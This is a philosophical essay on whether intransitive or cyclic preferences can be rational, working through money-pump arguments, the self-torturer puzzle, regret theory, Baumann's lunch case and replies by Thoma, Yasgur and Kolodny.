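Suppose someone accepts electric shocks for money. She accepts an increase in voltage if the cube root of the extra dollars is at least as large as the number of extra volts. The cube root of 2 is about 1.26, so she accepts one volt for $2, and then another for another $2. But the cube root of 4 is about 1.59, so she would rather have nothing than two volts and $4, and her preferences form a cycle. If someone makes her the $2 offer twice, she will end up with one volt and $2 or with two volts and $4. On this view, she has no reason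 to regret either result if she would have accepted either one when faced with all three possibilities at once.

The view does not excuse every way of choosing with cyclic preferences, however. Suppose A is the only job Mr. S. would take from the full menu. The department head asks him to attend one of two meetings. At one he can choose between A and C, and at the other between B and C. He will take C at the first meeting or B at the second, so he cannot get A, although nobody is preventing him. He can avoid this by being willing to take either A or B from the full menu. He would then accept the associate professorship when all three jobs were available, but refuse it if the assistant professorship were withdrawn. *Rational choice* calls this behaviour odd but not irrational, because it never frustrates his own aims.

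## The view that intransitive preferences can be rational

*Rational choice* argues that cyclic preferences can be excused because they need not frustrate anyone's aims. Other critics start from cases where each preference looks reasonable by itself but the set is intransitive. These cases challenge different parts of the axiom, so a reply to one may not work against another.

### Sugar below the threshold of taste

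In the mildest case, only indifference is intransitive. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that the usual theory requires people to detect every difference in utility. He imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and 401 cups ranging from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she prefers the first cup to the last.

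We can model her by giving each cup x a number u(x) and supposing she prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ, where δ is the largest difference she fails to notice. Her strict preferences are then transitive, because if u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than δ, and u(y) exceeds u(z) by more than δ, then u(x) exceeds u(z) by more than 2δ. Only her indifference is intransitive. Suppose she notices a difference only when two cups are more than half a cube apart. She is indifferent between 1 cube and 1.4, and between 1.4 and 1.8, but she prefers 1 to 1.8.

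One response is to keep transitivity as a simplification. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the standard model as an idealization that sets the smallest noticeable difference to zero. That is a good reason to ignore small thresholds in economics, but it doesn't show that a person with a threshold is making a mistake.

A more ambitious reply is that she isn't indifferent. She prefers the 1-cube cup to the 1.8-cube cup, yet has no preference between either of them and the 1.4-cube cup. This pattern is typical of preferential gaps, so perhaps she violates completeness rather than transitivity. But offering her a penny with one of two cups that taste the same to her would lead her to choose that cup, whereas an extra dollar made no difference to the traveller choosing between Austin and Boston. Her attitude resembles a preferential gap when we vary the sugar but indifference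 when we vary the money, so the reply is inconclusive.

In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, the philosopher Peter Baumann imagines paying a coffee drinker one cent for each grain of sugar in her cup. She can't taste a single grain, so she would be indifferent to adding one without the money, and with it she always prefers one more grain and one more cent. But she finds coffee with 10,000 grains so disgusting that she would rather have one grain and one cent than 10,000 grains and $100. Her strict preferences therefore form a cycle. Baumann observes that philosophers accept intransitive indifference more readily than intransitive preference, and he suggests that if the first is unproblematic, so is the second. Someone confident that the cycle is irrational can instead conclude that something was already wrong with her indifference.

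### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a case with the same structure and higher stakes in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, first published in 1990. A man agrees to wear a medical device that sends an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out different settings, and then he must either stay where he was or advance by one. He receives $10,000 each time he advances, but he can never go back to a lower setting afterwards.

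The self-torturer always prefers the next setting, because he feels no worse there and is $10,000 richer. But at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that, as White (2017) describes the case, he would return all $10,000,000 to turn the device off. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but 0 to 1,000. The case is an objection to acyclicity. Quinn thought most of us are like the self-torturer in some way. For example, we like to eat but also care about our appearance.

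Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that the story contradicts itself. They compare it to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if it never did, a single grain would be a heap. Suppose the self-torturer goes up the dial in order and repeatedly records his discomfort at each setting, using labels such as "none", "mild pain" and "great pain". His reports at a setting may vary, so each setting has a distribution of reports. Suppose also that two settings feel the same when these distributions are identical. If every setting felt the same as the next, all the distributions would be identical, and 1,000 would feel the same as 0. But 0 is painless and 1,000 is excruciating, so at least one pair of neighbouring settings must feel different.

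This doesn't require him to have unusually fine senses. Voorhoeve and Binmore point out that a meter that displays only whole kilovolts must at some point switch from 0 to 1 as the voltage rises, however small the increments. They can also explain why he might miss the difference when he compares two neighbouring settings in isolation. Perhaps he reports "great pain" half the time at both 750 and 751 when he switches back and forth between them, but 51% of the time at 750 and 49% of the time at 751 when he comes to each straight from 0. *Puzzle of Self Torturer* (2011) makes the underlying point that two settings can feel different even if he can't tell them apart, because identity is transitive and being unable to tell things apart is not.

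Baumann denies that his coffee case is a bad sorites argument. The case uses the comparison "as good as", which could be perfectly sharp, and intransitive indifference needs only three options. He can also grant that some neighbouring cups taste slightly different, because he needs only the drinker to be indifferent between them. The contradiction Voorhoeve and Binmore find is in Quinn's description of how the settings feel, so it doesn't refute every example with thresholds.

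It doesn't fully resolve the puzzle of the self-torturer either. Suppose he has an 18% chance of slight discomfort at any given time at setting 10, and a 19% chance at setting 11. He may well think an extra $10,000 is worth the added risk. In the philosopher Erik Carlson's revised version of the puzzle, some steps do increase the pain, but always so slightly that the money seems to outweigh the increase.

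Voorhoeve and Binmore answer this version by explaining how the self-torturer reaches his preferences. When two options are similar in one respect and differ clearly in another, people often ignore the first respect to save effort. Amos Tversky found this habit in experiments, and it can produce cyclic preferences. The self-torturer ignores the pain whenever he compares neighbouring settings, so he never asks himself whether $10,000 is worth the extra discomfort. He can't ignore the pain when he compares setting 0 with setting 1,000.

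Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that he instead compare every setting with 0 and put a price on the difference. For example, he might accept no less than $60,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to setting 11, with its money and pain, but pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to setting 749. Then 11 is better than 749. (He would have to compare settings close to 0 with a more distant one, or he might start ignoring the pain again.) Ranking settings by price guarantees transitivity, so a sceptic may ask why he should trust this ranking more than his original preferences. Voorhoeve and Binmore would have him check whether he gets the same ranking when he prices the settings against 1,000, and whether it matches his direct comparisons of settings that are far apart.

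Simple arithmetic also supports them. If the value of the money and the badness of the pain each add up from step to step, and the pain at 1,000 outweighs $10,000,000, then the average step must add pain that outweighs $10,000. The value of the money probably doesn't add up this way, since the thousandth $10,000 is worth less to him than the first, but that makes the late steps even less attractive. To keep all his preferences, he must say that the whole pain is worse than the sum of what the steps add, which is strange because the pain arrives only through those steps.

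### Pains that get milder and longer

Rachels and Temkin avoid the contradiction in Quinn's story by making every step noticeable. Carlson quotes a sequence from Rachels in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*. It begins with a year of excruciating agony (A), followed by 100 years of slightly less intense pain (B) and 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than that (C). The pain continues to weaken and last a hundred times longer at each step, until the last outcome, Z, is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each step seems to make things worse, because a slight reduction in intensity hardly compensates for pain that lasts a hundred times as long. Yet Rachels judges Z to be better than A. Temkin gives a similar sequence of very long lives, from one with two years of torture to one with a hangnail that hurts for thousands of years.

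If Z is better than A, then "better than" has a cycle, and so do the preferences of anyone who always prefers the better outcome. If Z is merely not worse than A, "better than" is acyclic but still intransitive.

*Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* (Binmore and Voorhoeve 2003) argued that such preferences need not be intransitive. In Zeno's paradox, Achilles seems unable to catch a tortoise because each time he reaches where it was, it has crawled ahead again, though by a shorter distance. Similarly, if each reduction in the intensity of pain is smaller than the last, the sequence may never reach mild pain.

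A scoring rule illustrates how this could work. Suppose the badness of a pain of intensity i that lasts d years is i × d/(d + 1). Longer pains are worse, but the score never reaches i. A year of pain at intensity 100 scores 50, so it is worse than pain at intensity 10, however long that lasts. For every pain, there is also a slightly milder one that would be worse if it lasted long enough. But the reduction in intensity has to be smaller than i/(d + 1), which shrinks as the pains get longer. If we start with the year at intensity 100 and move to a worse pain at every step, the intensity never falls as low as 50.

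Carlson thinks this exposes only a technical flaw. Rachels and Temkin can claim that there is one fixed reduction in intensity, perhaps a very small one, that a longer duration can always outweigh. A finite number of such steps leads from agony to mild pain. Carlson finds this claim as plausible as the weaker one. He adds that people can probably distinguish only finitely many intensities, so noticeable reductions can't go on shrinking forever.

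With fixed reductions, a defender of transitivity who agrees that Z is better than A must deny that every step is for the worse. The scoring rule does so surprisingly early if the intensity falls by one point each time:

| Outcome | Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 50.00 |
| B | 99 | 100 | 98.02 |
| C | 98 | 10,000 | 97.99 |

By this rule, 10,000 years at intensity 98 is slightly better than 100 years at 99, which few people would accept. Any other rule must also have an exception, though in a different place.

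The alternative is to say that Z is worse than A after all. According to Qizilbash (2005), in *Transitivity and Vagueness*, Broome suggests rejecting the claim that creates this kind of discontinuity, that no amount of a lesser bad could outweigh a greater one. One reason to reject it is that our reaction to "mild pain" may barely change when someone adds another twenty zeros to a duration of 10⁵⁰ years, which is already vastly longer than the universe has existed. Kraut, reviewing Temkin's *Rethinking the Good*, similarly thinks that an example in which ever more people suffer from ever milder depression works only because the imagination is free to run wild, though he accepts the conceptual point.

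Qizilbash hopes to keep both transitivity and the discontinuity. Developing an account by the philosopher James Griffin, he argues that the discontinuity may seem implausible only because we have not allowed for vagueness. A discontinuity seems to require an exact intensity below which no duration is long enough to make the pain worse than a year of agony, and it would be odd if that line fell between two nearly identical pains. But a few grains of sand are not a heap, even though there is no exact number at which a heap stops being a heap. If the line between the two kinds of pain is similarly vague, some steps in the middle of the sequence may be neither clearly for the worse nor clearly not. In that case, even if no step contains a sharp line, it would not follow that every step is for the worse.

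This is the best reply to Rachels and Temkin, because it explains why the sequence is persuasive without calling any single step an obvious improvement. Its weakness is that the steps don't look like borderline cases. A pain that is nearly as intense as one in the middle of the sequence, but lasts a hundred times longer, seems clearly worse, not just arguably worse. Kraut agrees with Temkin that the comparison with heaps can't by itself discredit such judgements. A single hair can make the difference between being bald and not being bald, but that is no reason to think that making a pain last a hundred times longer fails to outweigh a slight reduction in its intensity.

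As Kraut explains, Temkin thinks that several things we firmly believe are inconsistent with one another, and that we don't yet know which to give up. Temkin does not conclude that transitivity is false.

### Regret

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982. People who choose under uncertainty often imagine learning that the other option would have turned out better, and the theory lets them take this into account. They compare two options state by state, where a state is one way the world might turn out. If state s has probability pₛ, and A and B would pay aₛ and bₛ in that state, then

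A ≻ B if and only if Σ pₛ Q(aₛ − bₛ) > 0.

The function Q measures how much each difference matters. A loss counts exactly as much as a gain of the same size, so Q(−d) = −Q(d), but large differences count for more than their share. (For simplicity, the payoffs here are already in units of utility.) Suppose there are three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
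| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If Q(d) = d, the differences between any two options add up to zero, and the agent is indifferent among all three. If Q(d) = d³, we get a cycle:

| Comparison | Differences | Cubes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | −1, −1, 2 | −1, −1, 8 | 6 |
| B with C | −1, 2, −1 | −1, 8, −1 | 6 |
| C with A | 2, −1, −1 | 8, −1, −1 | 6 |

Each sum is positive and remains so when multiplied by the probability of one third, so A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. B does slightly better than A in two states, but if the agent chose B, in state 3 she would get 1 and know that A would have given her 3. She cares more about avoiding one large regret than about two small gains. This is another argument against acyclicity, but unlike the self-torturer's cycle, it doesn't depend on differences too small to notice.

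The obvious reply is that A, B and C each give her a one-in-three chance of 1, of 2 and of 3. If she pays a small fee to exchange B for A, she has the same chances as before and less money. Someone who cares only about what she might receive and how likely she is to receive it has no reason to make the exchange.

A defender of regret theory can say that regret makes a person worse off. Getting 1 when she could have had 3 hurts more than getting 1 when she could have had 2, and it is not irrational to want to avoid that. But then the numbers in the table leave out something she cares about. If we include her regret in the results, the three options no longer offer the same chances of the same results, and it is unclear whether she still has a cycle among three options or has compared more than three.

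Baumann also permits cycles, but he can't easily use this one. He discusses a choice like the one between Gustafsson's lotteries, in which dominance favours one of two acts that offer the same results with the same probabilities. He thinks ranking that act higher would be implausible and would rather modify the principle of dominance. By that standard, the regretful agent should be indifferent among A, B and C.

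### Differences that do not add up

Baumann's own main case needs neither probabilities nor imperceptible differences. Fred is choosing lunch. He can have a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or a saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he prefers the spaghetti to the pizza and the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. But an extra $4 does matter, and he isn't that fond of saltimbocca, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. Baumann assigns numbers to the advantages that one meal has over another:

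| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

The taste column adds up to zero, as it should when we return to the meal we started with. The price column adds up to 0.797. If it also added up to zero, the totals would too, and they could not all be positive. The cycle is therefore due to the way Fred treats money. Baumann calls a consideration "non-linear" when, as here, doubling a difference does not double its importance. Cubing the differences in regret theory has a similar effect, with states in place of taste and price.

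Baumann concludes that transitivity binds people who care about only one thing, or about several things that are all linear. Kurt cares only about the taste of fruit, so he is irrational to prefer a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. Fred is not irrational, because his cycle results from two ordinary features of human choice, and Baumann thinks he should get a presumption of innocence. Baumann also argues that Fred can't do any better, and that nobody is obliged to do what he can't. When Fred faces such a cycle, he should simply pick a meal. Most important decisions involve several considerations, often non-linear ones, so Baumann expects rational cycles to be common.

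Baumann rejects the suggestion that Fred should judge each meal by itself and then compare the results, arguing that a meal has no absolute utility, only advantages and disadvantages compared with something else. But the method that Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend to the self-torturer is also comparative, and we can try it on Fred. If he compares everything with the pizza, the order is spaghetti, pizza, saltimbocca. If he compares everything with the spaghetti, it is saltimbocca, spaghetti, pizza. If he compares everything with the saltimbocca, it is pizza, saltimbocca, spaghetti. Voorhoeve and Binmore would tell him to reconsider which of his judgements he trusts.

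The cycle probably comes from Fred's treatment of money, which is uneven in the same way as Mr. S.'s. In Baumann's numbers, saving $4 at once matters about 400 times as much as saving $2 twice, though less extreme numbers would also produce the cycle. If Fred says on reflection that $4 does matter that much more, we can't show that he has miscalculated. But if he rounded $2 down to nothing because it was easier, he has a reason to change his mind that doesn't assume transitivity. Kraut suspects that Temkin chose a fireplace without knowing how often he would use it. Fred knows the prices and his own tastes, so his case is harder to dismiss.

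Baumann also holds that anything good is better than anything neutral, and that anything neutral is better than anything bad, since otherwise a cycle could make a bad option better than a good one. So rational cycles can occur only among options that are all good or all bad. Fred's lunches meet this condition, and so do Rachels's pains, but the self-torturer's settings seem not to. If 0 is neutral, setting 1 is good, because he gets $10,000 and feels no worse, and setting 1,000 is bad, because he would rather be at 0. If every setting is good, neutral or bad, then somewhere on the dial a good setting comes just before one that is not good. Baumann's restriction requires the self-torturer to prefer the good one, so he can't rationally prefer to advance at every step. The same goes for the coffee drinker if one grain and a cent is better than no grains and no money, which is in turn better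 than 10,000 grains and $100. Baumann could perhaps say that some options are neither good, neutral nor bad, but he would then be relying on the kind of vagueness or incomparability that defenders of transitivity use against such sequences.

He is also unpersuaded by the money pump argument. He says a rational person would refuse to continue once she saw what was going on. This reply doesn't work against the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent pays because she foresees every offer.

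### Sports teams, foraging animals and the purposes of models

The economist Paul Anand defended intransitive preferences in 1993, mainly by attacking the arguments against them. Veit summarises three of his replies. Anand objects that those who call a cycle a logical mistake assume preferences can't change when someone adds or removes options. He answers those who compare preference with length by comparing it instead with sport, where the best team may usually beat the second best and still lose to a weaker team whose style troubles it. He also questions whether a money pump shows anything, since it seems to assume that a person keeps the same preferences throughout her life.

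The last reply fails against the Upfront Money Pump, which needs only a few offers in quick succession. The reply about changing options is compatible with transitivity within a fixed set, as Handfield pointed out in response to Temkin. The sports comparison is more interesting, because it challenges acyclicity and the idea that preferences must be like measurements. Kraut reports that Temkin distinguishes between "consistently beats", which may form a cycle, and "is a better team", which depends on a team's results against the whole league. In response, Kraut imagines a league with only three teams, in which A always beats B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because of its strategy. He thinks there is a lot to be said for calling A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

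But suppose that Kraut has to buy one of the three teams. He says he could then rank them transitively by a second-best standard, such as which team scores the most runs. He thinks that if such a standard is usually available, cycles do little practical harm. It doesn't follow that preferences resemble matches more than lengths. As Veit reads him, Anand claims only that both comparisons are metaphors and that we have no prior reason to prefer one to the other. That challenges anyone who relies on Davidson's comparison alone, but it gives us no positive reason to think that a particular cycle is rational.

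Veit adds a case from biology in which intransitive choices seem to serve an animal well. In a model by Alasdair Houston and colleagues, an animal must survive the winter by choosing among three ways of foraging, which offer the same amount of food but differ in the chance of finding it and the risk of meeting a predator. The strategy that gives the animal the best chance of survival leads to intransitive choices when its energy reserves are neither very high nor very low. Veit agrees with the philosopher Samir Okasha that we should judge the whole strategy rather than each choice.

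This is a good reason not to infer irrationality from a list of choices, but it is a weaker argument against transitivity of preference. The model ranks strategies by the chance of survival, which is a number, so the ranking is transitive. The animal's choices between ways of foraging are a means to survival, and they may form a cycle because the value of each way depends on what the animal can do later. Mr. S. and Fred have no further goal that explains their cycles in this way.

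Veit sees no need to choose between theories with and without transitivity, because he thinks whether a model should include it depends on what the model is for. Transitivity often gives economists simple and accurate predictions, but for other purposes a model without it may explain more. In 1991 the mathematician Peter Fishburn hoped that research over the following decades would identify the best of the many alternatives to the standard theory. Veit notes that none has proved best in general, and he sees the variety of models as a success. Regret theory, for example, could describe how people buy lottery tickets without being a good guide to how they should buy them.

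As with Mr. S., this doesn't settle whether Fred should reconsider one of his preferences. That depends on whether the way he counts an extra $4 reflects what he cares about or is just a shortcut.

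## Whether any argument for transitivity starts from firmer premises

The money pump will persuade Mr. S. only if he accepts its premises, one of which is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. If he asks why he should believe that, any answer will use another principle, which he can also question. The answers must go on forever, return to a principle already in dispute, or stop at something he accepts without argument. Nobody has an endless supply of arguments, and a circular argument persuades only those who already accept part of it, so in practice everyone stops somewhere. People who treat transitivity as a primitive axiom can say that they have merely stopped earlier than Gustafsson.

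This answers the complaint that they offer no argument, but it doesn't show that justification should stop at transitivity. A derivation helps people who find its premises more credible than its conclusion, and not everyone does. Someone who sympathises with Fred's preferences about lunch may doubt transitivity and still be certain that nobody should pay $20 for a job he already has, so she can learn something from the money pump. By contrast, the blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* endorses transitivity but rejects Gustafsson's arguments, mainly because they rely on separability, the premise that what you should choose depends only on what you can still reach.

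The premises of an argument for transitivity sometimes include a special case of it, as in Gustafsson's method of breaking ties with small losses. But a special case can be easier to accept than the general rule. Someone who doubts transitivity because of Rachels's long sequence of pains may still agree that a small pay cut breaks a tie between two jobs. The method won't persuade anyone whose doubts are about ties.

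### How much confidence an argument can add

Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident in each of Gustafsson's six premises for acyclicity and thinks they are independent. Her confidence that all six are true should then be 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. Acyclicity follows from the premises, so she should be at least that confident in it. This gives her a reason to become more confident in acyclicity if she was only 60 per cent confident before, but if she was 99 per cent confident, she was already above the minimum.

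The doubter could instead keep her confidence in the conclusion at 60 per cent by lowering her confidence in each premise only slightly, from 95 per cent to just under 92. The proof shows that her opinions don't fit together but not which of them to change, just as transitivity doesn't determine which preference Mr. S. should give up.

The premises are probably not independent. Someone who accepts separability, for example, is more likely to accept backward induction, since both focus on what lies ahead. Suppose she is 95 per cent confident in each of the six premises. If she thinks they are either all true or all false, she can be 95 per cent confident in all six together. She can't consistently be less than 70 per cent confident, because a 5 per cent chance of error in each premise adds up to at most 30 per cent. But these premises establish only acyclicity. To reach the full axiom, Gustafsson's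 argument with lotteries adds completeness and a dominance principle. With eight independent premises at 95 per cent each, her confidence in all of them together would be about 66 per cent. Many philosophers would put completeness far lower than 95 per cent.

The premises must also use "preference" in the same sense. Yasgur (2011), in *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences*, discusses Michael Mandler's argument that the usual defences of completeness and transitivity use it in two senses. If a preference is just a choice, we can give anyone a preference between two options by threatening her with something much worse unless she takes one. But her choices may then not reflect what she thinks is good for her, so we can't conclude that a series of trades leaves her worse off in her own view. If a preference is a judgement about her welfare, trades can leave her worse off in that sense, but forcing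 her to take an option doesn't make her form a judgement. Gustafsson avoids this difficulty because he defines a preference as a disposition to rank options mentally when comparing them, and defends completeness with a money pump instead of forced choices. But that money pump is less convincing than the one against cycles.

Someone who doubts every argument for transitivity may still have good reason to believe the conclusion. Suppose she thinks that the argument from the meaning of "better", the money pump and the argument from having to choose each have an even chance of being sound. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. But arguments for the same conclusion tend to share assumptions. The money pump and the argument from having to choose, for instance, both rely on the assumption that preferences between pairs should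 guide us in more complicated situations. Suppose all three arguments relied on one premise that she considers 80 per cent likely, and each had a further premise of its own that she considers 62.5 per cent likely. Each would still have an even chance of being sound, but the probability that at least one is sound would fall to about 76 per cent. Adding more arguments with the same shared premise could not raise it above 80 per cent.

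The three arguments also support slightly different conclusions. All three are strongest against cycles and weaker against milder failures of transitivity, so together they support acyclicity more strongly than the full axiom.

### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected separability in favour of resolute choice, which means following a plan you have adopted even if you would otherwise choose differently. In the Upfront Money Pump, Mr. S. could decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and so keep the full professorship and his $20.

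The difficulty comes with the last offer, because Mr. S. prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship he holds. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to refuse, since this preference already takes into account everything Mr. S. cares about. A defender of resolute choice can answer that the plan serves him well, because without it he would have paid the $20. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it, because by the last offer Mr. S. can only keep the full professorship or take a job he likes better.

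This reply appeals to separability again, so it won't persuade someone who rejects separability. *On Money-Pump Arguments* claims that people can succeed in some situations only by rejecting it. In a well-known example devised by Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is stranded in the desert. A driver who is an excellent judge of character will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him when they arrive. Once they arrive, she can gain nothing by paying. But if she would refuse for that reason, the driver will foresee it and leave her in the desert. A defender of separability can say that it is rational for her to become someone who would pay, even though paying is irrational. Critics find it odd to call paying irrational when only people who would pay get a ride.

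Mr. S. might instead keep to his plan by changing his preferences when he adopts it, but then his preferences are no longer cyclic. Or adopting the plan might make him unable to accept the later offers. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can break their plans. If Mr. S. does have some way of binding himself to the plan, that is an extra option missing from the original story, and we can tell a version in which it isn't worth using.

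He might also come to care about keeping to his plans. He would then have to compare being an assistant professor who broke his plan with being a full professor who kept to it, and he might prefer the second. Gustafsson objects that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, so it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. He says the same of a desire not to be money-pumped, because a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that a purely formal decision theory would place no such limits on what people can care about. His defence of a structural requirement therefore depends on a claim about what is worth caring about. Many people value keeping their resolutions, and it is not obvious that they are mistaken.

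Resolute choice still gives Mr. S. no way to decide which plan to adopt, because whichever job he plans to end up with, he prefers another. So even if McClennen is right about plans, that doesn't affect the argument from having to choose.

### Exploiters who never appear

Few people will ever meet someone who knows their preferences and can arrange such offers. Richard Pettigrew has objected that a person may reasonably think she is unlikely ever to face an exploiter, and Parfit has objected that cyclic preferences may also have good effects. Gustafsson answers with the premise that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to be irrational in even one possible situation.

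We judge some things by what would happen in circumstances that never arise. A calculator that would give 54 for 7 × 8 is faulty even if nobody ever enters those numbers. But we can call it faulty because we know that the answer is 56. Other cases count against the premise. A mother who loves both her children might be able to save only one of them, and whatever she did, she would fail a child she loves. That possibility does not show that there is anything wrong with loving both. Gustafsson could reply that she would be unfortunate, not irrational, so his premise does not apply to her. But to say that Mr. S. is different, we need to know why his predicament is a failure of rationality and not just bad luck.

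### A cost or a symptom

People who cite the money pump may mean that intransitive preferences are costly, or that the loss exposes an existing inconsistency. On the first reading, the argument depends on how likely the loss is. Suppose Mr. S. thinks he has one chance in 10,000 of meeting someone who will take $20 from him. His expected loss is a fifth of a cent, and he might reasonably decide that this is too little to make him change his mind about his career.

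Something can also harm a person without being irrational. Yasgur considers an argument whose first premise is that whatever leads a person to suffer bad consequences is irrational, and whose second is that intransitive preferences do this in suitable circumstances. He points out that false beliefs do too. Yet a person can rationally believe something false, such as that her train leaves at noon when the timetable has a misprint. So the first premise must be wrong.

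A reader of Yasgur's blog post *The Money Pump and the Justification of the Transitivity Condition*, which makes this argument, suggested counting only consequences that are likely from the person's own perspective. This would excuse the passenger who misses her train, but also Mr. S. if he expects to meet no exploiters. It would be better to count only losses that people suffer even when they know everything relevant. The passenger misses her train because of something she doesn't know, whereas Mr. S. pays $20 even though he knows every offer in advance. Yasgur doubts that any revision of the premise could apply to intransitive preferences but not to false beliefs. This one seems to, but it doesn't explain why a loss suffered with full knowledge is a sign of irrationality.

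If the money pump exposes an existing inconsistency, it doesn't matter how likely the loss is, but we need to say what the inconsistency is. This is easier with Dutch-book arguments, the corresponding arguments about probability. Suppose Ann would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets are certain to bring her exactly $1, but she would pay $1.20 for them, so a bookmaker could profit by selling her both. Even if no bookmaker ever does, she values a certain dollar differently depending on whether it is split into two tickets.

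Mr. S. has not done anything like this. He has never given two verdicts on the same pair of jobs, and we can derive a contradiction from his three preferences only by assuming transitivity.

Brian Hedden has compared people who lose out through a series of their own choices to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does what is best for himself, and neither is irrational, but they end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached together. Perhaps Mr. S.'s earlier and later selves are in the same position. Gustafsson replies that the players have different preferences, whereas Mr. S. has the same preferences throughout and always knows what he has already chosen, so he should be able to coordinate with himself. It is strange if he can't. But shared preferences help people coordinate only if those preferences favour some result. Mr. S.'s don't, and we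 still need to know why that is a fault.

### Preferences as the only standard

Perhaps Mr. S.'s fault is that he serves his own aims badly. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) asks what those aims are. Decision theorists usually judge a person's choices by that person's preferences among complete outcomes, which include everything the person cares about. By that standard, Mr. S. does badly if he ends up with A⁻, the full professorship minus $20, because he prefers A. But he also prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C, so he does badly whichever option he ends up with. Thoma argues that Mr. S.'s preferences alone give no grounds for treating A⁻ as a special kind of failure. For instance, he prefers A⁻ to one of the other three options and prefers the other two to A⁻, and the same is true of B.

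Mr. S. prefers some other option to any he could choose, but Thoma doesn't think this makes him irrational either. Choosing an option to which you prefer no other is a good rule for people with transitive preferences, because it lets them do as well as possible by their own standard. Mr. S. can't follow it, so he may need a different rule. Defending transitivity by appealing to the rule is circular if we defend the rule only for people whose preferences are transitive. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, whom Thoma cites, also finds the argument question-begging. She adds that if the rule were what mattered, the lost money would be a distraction, since a single choice among the jobs already shows that Mr. S. can't follow it.

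Thoma goes too far when she claims that no rule based only on preferences among outcomes could exclude A⁻, the option with the fee, and allow the others. The lenient rule that Gustafsson considered for planning does this, so Mr. S.'s preferences are enough to single out A⁻ as a failure. However, he could satisfy the rule by choosing A, B or C while keeping his cyclic preferences. To use the rule as an objection to those preferences, we would also have to show that he can't rationally stick to a plan that avoids the fee.

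Thoma prefers to judge people by more basic desires, such as Mr. S.'s desires for money and rank. This makes it easy to explain what is wrong with A⁻, which leaves him with less money than he could have had with the same job and nothing in return. Gustafsson's premise about exploitation already relies on something similar, because whether an option is soured depends on which respects the agent cares about.

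But Mr. S.'s desires for money and rank may not determine a single correct ranking of the three jobs. If several rankings fit those desires, he can avoid the loss by acting against one of his preferences at the right moment, or by temporarily changing it. Thoma concludes that the money pump supports acyclicity only for people who want their dispositions to choose to remain stable over time and across situations. Many people therefore have a reason to accept the argument, but someone without that desire does not.

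It is also debatable whether people must always avoid ending up with less for nothing over a series of choices. Thoma discusses Broome's version of the story of Abraham, who can't compare the value of obeying God with the value of saving his son Isaac. Abraham sets out to sacrifice Isaac but turns back halfway up the mountain. He has lost some of his son's trust, which he could have kept by staying at home. Yet each decision may have been permissible when he made it. Thoma suggests as one response that some actions are irrational only as part of a series. She also thinks we would find Abraham more clearly irrational if he kept going up and down the mountain.

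In a later paper, Thoma argues that a money-pump argument fails if it relies on two standards at once: how well people do by the results they can still reach, and by the results they could have reached at the start. She thinks the two can conflict. Gustafsson answers that they never conflict for people who satisfy expected utility theory, so anyone forced to violate one of them is irrational. This follows if both standards are requirements of rationality. A critic may take the conflict as evidence that one of them is not, and the money-pump argument can't settle whether both are requirements because it assumes they are.

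### Value and the reason to be consistent

Yasgur thinks that transitivity, suitably qualified, is a requirement of rationality, but that its justification lies in the relation between rationality and value. His thesis treats reasons as the basic notion and defends transitivity only in certain domains.

An appeal to value, like the earlier argument from the meaning of "better", can provide the missing explanation of what is wrong with Mr. S., which is that at least one of his preferences is mistaken. But then the claim about value supports the conclusion by itself, and the money pump only draws attention to the mistake. The restriction to certain domains also makes sense, because this explanation hardly applies to mere tastes.

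Even if rationality requires transitivity, Mr. S. may ask what reason he has to comply. In 2005 Niko Kolodny asked this about structural requirements in general and doubted that we have any reason to satisfy them as such. He later argued, roughly, that when someone's attitudes conflict, at least one of them goes against the reasons that bear on it, and that this is enough to explain what is wrong. If the assistant professorship is worse than the full professorship, that is why Mr. S. should stop preferring it. He could make his preferences just as consistent by reversing his preference for A over B, which may be correct.

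On this view, we don't need a separate requirement of transitivity. A cycle matters only as evidence that one of the preferences lacks support. If someone's preferences among three curtain colours form a cycle, but her reasons permit each preference, she has nothing to correct.

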